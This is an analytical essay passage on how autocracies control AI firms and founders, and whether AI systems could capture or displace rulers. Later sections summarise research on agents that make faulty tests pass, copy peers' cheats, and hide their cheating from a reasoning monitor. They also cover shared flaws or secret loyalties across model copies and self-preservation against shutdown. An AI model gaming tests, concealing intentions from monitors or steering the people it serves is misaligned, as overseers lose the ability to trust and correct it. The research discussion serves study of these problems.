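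Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism, 2026) matters to AI companies because it lets government departments stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules such as those on exporting technology. The violation must also be one that may endanger "national industrial security or technological security", in Sinocism's translation. The article sets no time limit on these bans, while other offenders it covers face bans of six months to three years. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, except where doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer could first learn of a ban at the airport.

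Lawyers and outside scholars read the regulation differently. Song and Guan (2026), who advise companies on it, write that officials need an actual violation, cannot ban people merely because of their job or employer, and have not been given a new system of approval for travel. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian says the authorities could define the offenses vaguely and adjust them easily, so outsiders would learn what the rules meant only from actual cases. Dylan Loh, also quoted there, thinks the rules are partly meant as a warning. The lawyers and the scholars may both be right, since a narrow rule does not protect people much if officials need not explain how they applied it.

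The reported travel controls go further than the published regulation. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had handed over their passports and that the provincial government was screening people who wanted to invest in the company. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval before going abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said that officials choose whom to restrict by their importance to national technology goals and not by job title alone, according to Business Today (2026).

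The government has now extended its travel controls to private companies. It already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state companies, and sometimes by their families, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！* (2026).

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children now need approval even for short trips. The measure was not a general ban, and it was unclear whether it covered every restricted employee's family. The regulation does not explain this practice, because Article 4 concerns people who have broken rules themselves. But an executive whose family has to stay behind has a strong reason to come home from a business trip.

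The travel controls could also be a way of watching potential rivals, since a founder who cannot leave remains within reach of the police and cannot organize opposition from abroad. But the reported list includes senior researchers unknown to the public, who are valuable to a foreign employer but not dangerous to Xi. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had advised AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States because of worries about foreigners, who might learn secrets from them or detain them as bargaining chips.

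Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, offered an economic explanation, telling the German broadcaster DW that the curbs show deep concern about a weak economy and about money leaving the country. Prior cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that about $1 trillion of Chinese wealth left in the previous year, the most since records began in 2006. Capital flight may well partly explain the rule on outbound investment. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026) says the rule is meant to protect investors and national security while promoting high-quality investment abroad. Capital flight is a weaker explanation for choosing people by their importance to technology goals, since a property developer can take out far more money than a researcher at DeepSeek.

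The economist Alicia Garcia-Herrero points out that companies "cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane". Bloomberg suggested that travel restrictions might also lead ambitious engineers to leave China early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict, according to a second Newtalk report. The same article found no evidence that the Manus sale had directly caused the new restrictions on families.

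### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

On September 10, 2026, the American developer Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of secretly sending their customers' requests to its Claude models and collecting the answers. Developers can train their own models on such answers, a technique called distillation. About twelve days later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing unnamed sources, that China's Cyberspace Administration was investigating two of the companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

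*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) adds that regulators summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, but had not decided on a penalty. The regulator can order a company to withdraw a product without going to court, so a summons is serious even if no penalty follows.

The choice of companies helps distinguish between the two explanations. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba was responsible for more than 151 million of roughly 190 million exchanges with Claude (about 80 percent), and DeepSeek and Moonshot together for about 35 million (18 percent). Alibaba is also by far the largest of these companies and the one the party had already humbled. If regulators had wanted an excuse to weaken a powerful firm, Anthropic had just given them a very good one to use against Alibaba.

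Jing Yang, one of the journalists who broke the story, says they concentrated on the two smaller companies because of the examples in Anthropic's report. The Israeli news site Ynet (2026) reports that some of the requests concerned military sites. The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) relays that officials feared exposing sensitive military, police and company data to Americans. The leak they feared differs from losing engineers, since the Chinese firms were apparently sending Chinese secrets out to bring American technology in.

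None of the measures in 2025–26 broke up an AI company or forced a founder to give up shares. The screening of DeepSeek's investors comes closest to suggesting that officials feared a rival, because an official who decides who may invest also decides who gains influence over the company. But the screening could equally have been meant to keep out foreign investors, and the report does not establish which motive mattered more.

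### Russia's choice of owners

A government that does not trust independent founders can give control of AI to people it trusts more. Quinlivan describes rulers doing the same with tank brigades, which they give to commanders tied to them by "special loyalties."

Yandex, Russia's leading search company, had a Dutch parent company and shares traded in New York. Since 2009, Sberbank, the country's largest bank, had held a golden share in Yandex that let it veto the sale of a large stake. In 2019 a member of parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies, and Yandex's share price fell sharply. Yandex then negotiated a compromise that transferred the golden share to a new "public interest foundation". The foundation could block large share purchases and stop the company from handing important technology or Russians' personal data to foreigners. It could also temporarily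 replace the head of the Russian business in certain circumstances.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it became clearer which owners the government preferred. Yandex sold its news service to VK, a social media company under state-linked control. VK's chief executive, Vladimir Kiriyenko, was the son of Sergei Kiriyenko, a deputy head of the presidential administration. Yandex's co-founder Arkady Volozh had by then resigned as chief executive after the European Union imposed sanctions on him. In August 2023, from Israel, he called the invasion "barbaric".

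In July 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company completed the sale of its Russian business to Yandex managers and a group of Russian investors. The price was 475 billion rubles (about $5 billion), after the discount of at least 50% that Russia required from sellers based in "unfriendly" countries. Yandex co-founder Arkady Volozh kept several smaller businesses outside Russia, which became the AI computing company Nebius, and more than a thousand employees went with them.

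China stopped Manus's founders from leaving and kept its technology. Russia let Volozh and many engineers go, but kept Yandex's search engine, maps and most of its AI work with owners acceptable to the Kremlin. Russia seems to have feared a rival more than a leak. The case is not a clean test, because Western sanctions had already made the old ownership nearly impossible and the parent company wanted to leave.

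The Russian state already controlled another AI developer. It owns just over half of Sberbank, whose chief executive, Herman Gref, has known Vladimir Putin since both worked for the city government of St. Petersburg in the 1990s. Sberbank helped to draft Russia's national AI strategy in 2019 and released its own chatbot, GigaChat, in 2023. Gref's relationship with Putin surely helped Sberbank get this role, but the bank also had more money, data and programmers than almost any other Russian organization, so Putin did not have to sacrifice competence for loyalty. Yandex still develops its own models, so Sberbank has no monopoly and the government can compare the two.

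### The Gulf's royal AI companies

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. He is a brother of the president, Mohamed bin Zayed, and his national security adviser. He also oversees some of the country's largest investment funds and chairs Abu Dhabi's council on AI. In March 2023 the president named his own son crown prince of Abu Dhabi and made Tahnoon one of the emirate's two deputy rulers.

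Family ties make Tahnoon easier to trust than an outside founder, but he now has a role in security, money and AI. Lavrenti Beria held a similar combination of roles when his colleagues arrested him. Nothing public suggests that Tahnoon is disloyal, and the ruling family shares the country's wealth among its members, which gives them good reasons to stay on friendly terms. Still, he is much closer to being a rival power center than any Chinese AI founder.

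Saudi Arabia has put its new AI company even closer to its leadership. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 and chairs both the company and its owner, the Public Investment Fund, which is the state's main investment fund. This avoids the risk that an overseer might turn on the ruler, at least at board level.

The crown prince's record shows that he worries about rivals. In November 2017 he had princes and businessmen detained in a Riyadh hotel and pressed them to hand over assets. The same night, King Salman dismissed Prince Miteb bin Abdullah as head of the National Guard, a parallel army that Miteb's branch of the family had long controlled. Given this record, the crown prince was unlikely to let a cousin control a powerful new industry.

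Humain's state ownership is weak evidence of coup-proofing, however. The Public Investment Fund, which the crown prince chairs, also owns football clubs, an airline and an unfinished city. Neither Gulf state had a leading private AI company to bring under control. AI needs cheap energy and very large investments, which in both countries come mostly from the state or the ruling family. The two countries' AI companies would probably have had much the same owners even if nobody had been thinking about coups.

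G42 also depends on American chips, and under pressure from Washington it reduced its ties to Chinese technology companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Even with a trusted owner in charge, the ruler does not fully control the company, because its foreign suppliers can stop deliveries.

### Why founders are weaker than generals

Chinese leaders' mild treatment of AI founders makes sense if a rival power center needs capability, independence from the ruler and the ability to coordinate others. Alibaba had a fair amount of each in 2020. Its affiliates handled payments for most of the country, it owned newspapers and a stake in Weibo, and its founder, Jack Ma, had a large following. But Ma did not resist when regulators acted. He had no troops, and his fortune depended on permits that officials could withdraw.

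DeepSeek is even weaker as a rival power center. In early 2025 it had perhaps a few hundred employees, and Liang rarely spoke in public. Its capability matters greatly in competition with the United States but would be of little direct use in a struggle over who rules China. The party therefore has more reason to worry about Liang leaving the country than about his popularity.

That could change as officials come to rely on AI. Singer and Sheehan report that China's leaders have encouraged local governments to adopt it faster in critical infrastructure. A company that runs a model the police and ministries depend on could disrupt the state by switching the model off. For now DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so government offices can run copies on their own computers. Liang could not switch those copies off. If Chinese companies stop publishing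 their best models and rent them to the state instead, their founders will have much more leverage, and the state will have more reason to take a 1 percent stake with a seat on the board.

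## Whether an AI system could itself be the rival

Some writers think rulers should worry about AI models themselves, not only about the founders who build them. In their view, a capable enough AI system could push a dictator out or run the country through him, as guards and ministers have often done.

The argument that autocrats will treat advanced AI as a rival depends on four claims. It assumes that rulers act against whatever could remove or steer them, that advanced AI could do either, that rulers will notice this in time to act, and that restricting AI will harm them less than leaving it alone. If all four are true, autocracies should be among the governments most cautious about advanced AI.

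### Who makes the argument

The fullest case for the second step comes from Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. Harari's main example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, in control of his bodyguards and his communications with Rome. If Tiberius had moved against him openly, Sejanus could have held him on the island and told the Senate and the army that the emperor was too ill to travel. Tiberius saved himself by secretly winning over Macro, who commanded Rome's fire brigade and night watch. Macro brought Sejanus down and was rewarded with command of the Praetorian Guard. Harari writes that Macro had Tiberius killed a few years later, although ancient writers disagree about how the emperor died.

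Harari concludes that whoever controls the point where a ruler's information comes together holds the real power. An AI system that sorted a ruler's intelligence reports and screened his messages would occupy that point. In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian news site Spotmedia, Harari adds that dictatorships are much easier to capture this way than democracies. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, while in an autocracy it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". He told Nathan Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that this would be "like stealing candy from a baby".

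That comparison works best for personalist rulers. Under a ruling party or a junta, an inner circle can hold the ruler back, so a manipulator would have to fool its members too. Ordinary coup-proofing also makes a ruler harder to isolate. Tiberius escaped because he had a second armed force and could reach its commander without going through Sejanus. A ruler who replaced several competing agencies with one AI system would give up that protection.

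Harari may also be too confident that paranoia makes a ruler easy to manipulate. A paranoid ruler will believe almost anything about his defense minister, but he may be just as suspicious of a machine built and run by engineers he has never met. The Roman examples are mostly courtiers who got their way, and historians hear less about those whom emperors ignored.

Harari took nearly the opposite view in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He saw no reason to think that more intelligent machines would become conscious, and he associated rebellion with the conscious robots of science fiction. People should fear AI, he wrote, because "it will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel", which would help the powerful gain more power. He still sees no sign that computers are becoming conscious, but he no longer infers from this that they will do what their owners want. His example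 is Myanmar in 2016–17. Facebook had set its recommendation software to keep people on the site longer, and the software, without being conscious, did so by promoting hatred of the Rohingya minority.

The later view is better argued, because obedience depends on what a system does, not on whether it has feelings. Harari still holds half of the earlier view, that AI could make centralized government much more efficient by processing information that used to overwhelm Soviet officials. So he sees AI as both a help and a danger to dictators and advises them not to rush to embrace it, but he does not predict that they will follow this advice.

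Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, has made a prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. According to CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), he said the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, "because they want to be in control". He made the same point in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*, asking why leaders who like their power would let a Chinese company build something that took it away.

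Tegmark wants the United States to stop racing toward AGI, and his campaign would benefit if China were going to stop anyway. He could still be right that China will stop, but the party's behavior so far gives him little support. By 2025 DeepSeek and Alibaba had both publicly named AGI as a goal, and Xi met the founders of both companies that February. Either the party does not believe that building AGI means losing control of it, or it thinks the danger is still some way off.

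### What Musk told Chinese officials

Tegmark's evidence includes a story he heard from Elon Musk and repeated to CNBC. In Tegmark's account, Musk warned Chinese officials at a high-level meeting in early 2023 that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would control China in place of the Communist Party. Tegmark said that the officials reacted very strongly, that some of them "really hadn't thought about that", and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

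Musk gave his own account of the warning in a live audio conversation on Twitter on July 12, 2023. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he told China's leaders that if a 'digital superintelligence'* (2023) reports that he said he gave it during a trip to China that May. He thought Chinese leaders had taken it seriously because, as TechSpot quotes him, "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence", and he believed they were acting on regulation as a result.

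The dates do not support Tegmark's version. China's internet regulator published its draft rules on generative AI on April 11, about seven weeks before Musk arrived, and rules on recommendation algorithms had been in force since 2022. The final rules on generative AI came out on July 13, six weeks after he left. They deal mainly with what chatbots may say and how companies handle data and treat users. If Musk had frightened the regulators, the final rules would probably have been stricter than the April draft, but they were more lenient.

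There is good evidence that Musk says he gave the warning, but very little evidence of what effect it had. CNBC asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the story and got no immediate reply. Musk was also not a neutral witness, since he has a large Tesla factory in Shanghai and called himself "kind of pro-China" in the same conversation, as Dylan Butts reported in the South China Morning Post. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who also took part, assumed that AI would work as a tool for China's party leaders. He told Musk they would use it as an instrument of "total tech totalitarian control", according to Futurism's *Wake Up Sheeple*.

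### Whether software could remove a ruler

The first step of the argument, that rulers act against whatever could remove them, is only roughly true. Every ruler with a palace guard keeps a force nearby that could kill him. Hafez al-Asad tolerated his brother's Defense Companies until he himself fell ill. Rulers tolerate dangerous subordinates they need, and they would probably tolerate a dangerous AI system for the same reason.

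Autocrats would have more reason to act against AI if software could carry out a coup, but it commands no troops. Somebody has to walk into the palace and arrest the president. Armed drones do not yet change this much, because people still fuel, load and repair them.

It would also be hard for an AI system to attract followers. Most officers do not want to join a coup that fails, so each tries to guess what the others will do. A general can announce on television that the army supports him, and even if the claim is false, it becomes true if enough officers believe it. He can also promise them jobs and pardons. An AI system has no rank and no record of keeping such promises. An officer it asked to rebel would expect his colleagues to ignore the request, so he would ignore it too.

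One reply is that a system would not have to act in its own name. Sejanus's best chance would have been to lie about the emperor's health. A system that handled a ruler's communications could hold back a message or imitate his voice to give an order, and officers might obey because they thought everyone else would. This is possible, but it would work much better with a human accomplice who could take the palace and then govern. The ruler's rival would then be the accomplice, with the system's help.

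An AI system could also be a rival by making the ruler's orders ineffective. If it ran police communications, a breakdown during an uprising could bring down the government, even if the system had no plan or aims. AI developers have documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, but working around a restriction to finish a job is very different from seeking control of a government.

Of the three criteria for a rival (capability, independence and the ability to coordinate others), today's AI systems are weakest on the last. The claim that AI could remove a ruler by itself is not yet convincing, but it is much more plausible that AI could steer a ruler's decisions, since the ruler would only have to listen to its advice.

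### Advice that captures a ruler

In a thought experiment in *Nexus*, a dictator's security algorithm wakes him in the night to warn that his defense minister is about to stage a coup. He may be dead by morning if he ignores a correct warning, but if he has the minister shot, he has let the algorithm decide who lives and who commands the army.

An AI system could be dangerous to a ruler even if it had no ambitions. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 minister in 100 is plotting in any given year, and that the system flags 90 percent of plotters but also 5 percent of loyal ministers. Among 1,000 ministers, it would flag 9 of the 10 plotters and about 50 of the 990 who are loyal. Only about 15 percent of its warnings would be correct, and a ruler who acted on all of them would remove more than five loyal ministers for each plotter. He would have trouble discovering this, because the ministers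 he executed would have no later chance to show they were loyal. After a few years, the system's errors would have done much to determine who remained in the government.

The errors could also be deliberate. A security chief who controlled the reports going into the system could use it to get rid of competitors, and the ruler would see only the system's warning, with no obvious sign of a personal motive behind it. Harari treats the algorithm as the new Sejanus, but the person who supplies its data seems to fit the part at least as well and is a more familiar danger.

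All this is a serious problem for the third step, that rulers will notice in time. A general who is becoming too powerful acquires troops and followers, and rivals have good reason to report him. A system that steers the ruler through advice may just look like a good adviser, and the more often it is right, the less he checks it. Harari has said that the only thing still missing for an algorithmic takeover is for the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough. Good results would build that trust, so a ruler could be losing control while he was most satisfied with the system.

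A ruler could set up a body of experts to check the AI. Harari argues that an institution strong enough to supervise the system would also be strong enough to limit the ruler. This is the guardianship dilemma again, and Lavrenti Beria's career shows that the fear is reasonable. But Stalin understood the physics of the bomb no better than a modern ruler understands machine learning, and he still kept Beria, who oversaw the bomb project, in check for as long as he lived.

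Harari calls dictators the weakest spot in humanity's defenses against AI. He thinks they may hand power to an AI system because they distrust the people around them and are used to the idea of an infallible leader or party. If he is right, fear of subordinates would make a ruler less careful about AI, and the argument that rulers will be wary of it would fail at its third step even though the danger was real.

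### What restraint would cost

A ruler who did notice might still go ahead because a foreign rival was doing so. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called this a suicide race, arguing that whichever country gets AGI first will lose control of it.

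Whether a ruler builds advanced AI can depend on whether a foreign rival also holds back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he sees a 10 percent chance of losing power to the system or the people who run it if he builds it, and a 15 percent chance of losing power to the rival if he falls behind. He will build it, even though he takes the danger seriously. If the rival also agreed to stop, and this cut the risk of holding back to 2 percent, he would rather stop.

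If Tegmark is right, the 10 percent should be close to 100. But he also thinks the first country to lose control will ruin things for everyone, in which case a ruler who holds back alone gains very little. His argument gives rulers a reason to want everyone to stop, but a much weaker reason to stop first, as his remark about a world without the United States would require.

Restraint also carries political risks at home. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, points out that governments without real elections often justify their rule by economic growth, so they cannot easily pass up a technology that promises more of it. Veitch thinks adopting AI will hurt them too, because AI that delivers growth by replacing workers will also leave more citizens unemployed and angry. An autocrat would probably still put growth first and deal with that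 anger later.

Rulers can also limit AI without banning it, for example by keeping it away from the bodyguards and the army's communications while using it to collect taxes. The fourth step of the argument is most plausible for limits like these, which have few drawbacks and protect the places where a coup would happen.

### Pay, kinship and punishment

A ruler who puts AI in sensitive posts will want some assurance of its loyalty, and could try the coup-proofing methods that rulers have tried on people.

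Pay keeps officers loyal because they expect to lose it if the ruler falls. An AI system does not earn a salary or own property, so neither the ruler nor a plotter can buy its loyalty with money, although a plotter who can get messages to the system may be able to change what it does. The closest equivalent to pay is the scoring used in training, when developers adjust a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. But training shapes how the model behaves and then ends. It does not give the system the continuing stake in the government's survival that an import license gives a Syrian colonel.

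**Kinship** has no real equivalent for an AI model. New rulers can take over the computers and give the model new instructions the same day, so a change of government doesn't threaten it as it would have threatened the Asads' Alawite officers. The model is an extreme case of the capable finance minister who would be just as useful to the next regime. However, the ruler never runs short of trusted recruits, because operators can make as many copies of a model as their computers can run.

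A developer could train a model to favor the ruler, but Harari sees a difficulty in this too, because authoritarian governments say one thing and expect another. Russia's constitution promises free speech, for example, but Russians know not to rely on it. A model that learned from official texts might take the promise literally. However, models also learn many unwritten conventions from their training, so this looks more like an embarrassment than a threat to the regime. It still suggests that an autocrat's real wishes are hard to write down.

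Veitch's argument matters most for **fear of punishment**. He uses the term "a-legality" for power that the law cannot classify as legal or illegal, and so cannot hold to account. He applies it to autonomous AI and argues that authoritarian states are no better placed than democracies to hold such systems to account. These states rule partly by threatening people, but an AI agent cannot meaningfully stand trial or go to prison, and it can copy itself or move elsewhere. He thinks positive loyalty fails for a similar reason. A system can imitate devotion to the party, but this "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in human terms.

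Veitch is right that threats will not work on software as they do on people, but this may not matter much to a ruler. Rulers punish generals because they cannot directly change what generals think. Operators who control the computers an AI system runs on can switch it off, delete it or retrain it, all of which are more thorough than prison. Veitch's hardest case is an agent that runs on a decentralized network and pays for its own computing, so that no government can easily shut it down. An autocrat seems to have little reason to use such an agent in the defense ministry.

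A ruler needs an AI system to behave loyally, including during a coup attempt, whether or not it feels loyal. He also needs to know in advance that it will. Veitch expects autonomous systems to develop in ways that nobody can align with a regime's values, but he offers no experiments to show it. Even without that evidence, the ruler still has the problem of predicting how the system will behave in a coup.

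The threat of deletion would influence an AI system only if the system acted in some way to preserve itself, and such a system might also resist when its operators tried to switch it off. A system that did not try to preserve itself would be safer for the ruler, but he could not control it by threatening to delete it.

He can still frighten the operators, but engineers who expected prison for a disloyal model would have every reason not to report one.

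### Rotation and surveillance

Wiping an AI agent's memory and starting a fresh copy is the equivalent of rotating officers, and it may work better.

The evidence comes from 17 experiments on six leading models, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one of the required tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code merely to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing the expected wrong answer into the program. In many of the experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' work, which often included a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

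Some agents solved a problem whose record contained an accepted cheat, then moved to a second problem whose record was empty. Seventy percent of them cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of agents who had started with an empty record. In another experiment, a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes. The cheating rates were then 39 and 32 percent, so switching to a fresh agent removed most of the effect.

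Rotation of this kind removes what an agent has picked up on the job, but not a disposition the model acquired in training, because the replacement agent runs on the same model. To remove that disposition, the ruler would have to replace the model itself, which becomes harder as more of the government depends on it.

**Surveillance** also looks easier at first. Operators can record everything an AI agent reads, writes and does. They can also put copies of it through a staged coup a thousand times and count how often it reports the plotters, a test no ruler could run on a general.

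An AI agent may behave differently in a staged coup than in a real one, and punishing what surveillance uncovers can make the surveillance less informative. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the reasoning that a model wrote out before it acted, and detected cheating well. When the researchers trained the model heavily with the monitor's verdict as part of the training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to, much as people in police states learn to hide their intentions.

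A large government would also produce too many records for human officials to read, so other AI systems would have to do most of the monitoring. Surveillance would then work only if one AI system could be relied on to check another.

### Guards that fail together

Counterbalancing works on people largely because, as De Bruin found, it gives some soldiers a reason to resist a coup. AI systems have no careers or privileges to protect, so a ruler who uses one AI system to check another has to rely on the two making different mistakes.

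Copies of one model will often make the same mistakes because they have the same weights. A message that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest, and if someone has given the model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a person other than its apparent master, every copy has it. Suppose three AI guards each miss 10 percent of plots. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same plot 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If half of each guard's misses come from a flaw they all share, that rises to about 5 percent, or fifty times as often, and adding a fourth copy would hardly reduce it.

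Models from different developers should share fewer flaws, but they probably still share some, because they are trained on much of the same text and sometimes, through distillation, on one another's outputs. If Anthropic's accusation against the seven Chinese companies is correct, models that a ruler bought from two competing firms could both have inherited habits from Claude.

Another problem is that agents can pass bad behavior to one another, as Vaid's experiments show. When the record showed that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the latest code of six neighbors, and planted a single agent that always cheated. Over three further rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent. Of the agents with a cheating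 neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents could still see those cheats in the record, nearly all labeled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents cheated too.

A correct program could not pass the faulty test, and agents could see in the record a method that did, so their copying does not amount to a conspiracy. Copying a shortcut is also much less serious than joining a coup, and Vaid tested only programming tasks, mostly with one OpenAI model. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. But a ruler who expects AI guards to restrain one another should worry that an example was enough to get most of the agents to do what their instructions plainly forbade.

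Some of the results are more encouraging for an autocrat. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it was checking and still caught almost everything, so copies can police each other when they have separate jobs. Informers also helped. In one setting, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and only 2 after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the check had accepted the cheat. In that case 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label. Agents went along with what the authorities appeared to have approved, so a plotter who could forge that approval would have a considerable advantage.

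A ruler could respond by isolating the AI guards from each other, as Egypt's rulers did with their security agencies. This would prevent the guards from copying each other's work, but it would also prevent them from warning each other, and it would not fix a flaw they had from the start.

Using different models looks more promising. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the experiments, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so one company's models can't be assumed to be reliable guards. Still, two models can react very differently to the same opportunity to cheat, which is what counterbalancing requires. An autocrat whose country has only one capable developer would have to get the second model from abroad.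 If he rented it, the foreign supplier could change it or cut it off.

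## The case for replacing soldiers and officials with obedient AI

An AI guard can have serious flaws and still be more reliable than the people it replaces. Soldiers, police and officials can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or wait to see who is winning, and a ruler may not learn which of them will do so until a crisis.

Even an autocrat's close allies can come under suspicion. In September 2026 China's leaders expelled two top generals from the Communist Party and the armed forces, accusing them of disloyalty and corruption (The Straits Times, *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, 2026). One of them, Zhang Youxia, was a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission and had been close to Xi Jinping. The leadership's accusation doesn't prove that Zhang plotted anything, but a ruler who cannot trust such a close ally has an obvious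 use for AI soldiers without private opinions.

### General Xu's refusal in 1989

In May 1989, after students had occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing for weeks, China's leaders decided to impose martial law. Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from the capital. On May 18 he was in the hospital when his headquarters called him to a meeting, where his superiors told him to send 15,000 soldiers into Beijing by May 20, with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armored vehicles.

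Xu's refusal became famous, but the details remained unclear until November 2025, when a six-hour video of his secret court-martial appeared online. Wu Renhua, a historian and one of the people who posted it, says he checked it carefully. Two other historians told The New York Times that they saw no reason to doubt it (*The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*, 2025).

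According to the English transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu began with practical questions, such as which weapons his men should bring. He then objected that the protests were a mass political movement, which the leaders should settle by political means. He said that if they needed force, the police should be enough, and the field army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He added that the battle lines are clear in a war, but here "good people and bad people are mixed together". Another general at the meeting testified that the room went silent for about a minute.

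Xu's disobedience had limits. He passed the order on to his army's political commissar over a secure telephone, and told the court that he thought the unit should carry it out but did not want to take part himself. The indictment, translated in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), quotes him as calling it inappropriate to issue such an order in the party's name, which Xu denied having said. The day after the meeting, he agreed to go with the army if it entered Beijing, but it was too late. His superiors dismissed him on May 23, and the court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

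After his refusal, the 38th Army still shot its way into Beijing in early June under a new commander, in an operation that killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. A ruler can evidently survive one general's refusal if the next officer obeys, but other officers may follow the first. The leadership seems to have anticipated this risk. Wu notes that it gave the martial law orders orally, and suggests that it may have summoned generals one at a time to stop them from sharing their doubts.

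### The attack that never came in 1991

The plotters who held Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea in August 1991 also had to deal with Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who was in the parliament building in Moscow with tens of thousands of people outside. According to The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991 Grozny in 1995*, they planned for paratroopers to open corridors through the crowd so that Alpha Group, the KGB's elite anti-terrorist unit, could clear the building room by room.

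Deseret News' *KGB troops rebuffed plotters* reports an interview Yeltsin gave a few days later. He said that KGB leaders took about 20 Alpha commanders aside one by one and threatened them with court-martial and execution, but all of them refused to attack. They refused again when the leaders gathered them in a gym. The attack was due at 6 p.m. on August 20 but slipped four times, finally to 3 a.m., and Yeltsin still held the building at dawn.

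Yeltsin had reason to praise these men because he now needed their support. Golts (2011), in *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup*, dates the refusal a day earlier and attributes much of it to self-interest. The army had taken the blame for killing civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 on unwritten orders, and the plotters also refused to put anything in writing. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, kept on good terms with both sides. He told Yeltsin that his troops had come to protect him, while the plotters heard that the troops had taken control of the parliament.

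It is also unclear how much the refusals mattered. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, says key army units ultimately disobeyed orders and sided with the opposition. The Spectator's *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union* (2026), a review of a new history by Robert Service, says the army's refusal to fire on protesters guaranteed that the plot would fail. But Grachev later testified that he had thought the plan dubious and kept his opinion to himself. The defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, halted the troops after hearing how large the crowd was. Perhaps the commanders' reluctance mattered mostly because Yazov could sense it and did not want to find out whether they would obey.

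The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup had tanks in Moscow but could not get anyone to use them against the crowd. Xi Jinping seems to have thought hard about that failure and about the Tiananmen protests of 1989. An Economist article, *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters*, says he has often drawn the lesson that the army must belong to the party and stay under its control.

### How reliance on people restrains a ruler

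*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve human interests partly because they need people to do the work. In the security apparatus (police, intelligence services and armed forces), this dependence limits a ruler in two ways. If the government badly mistreats these forces, or the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand by while somebody else does. Their members can also refuse particular orders, together or individually.

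AI could weaken both limits by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A government that relies on autonomous military units has fewer soldiers to keep happy, and better surveillance might let it stop unrest before a crowd gathers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers need less from their citizens and so can listen to them less.

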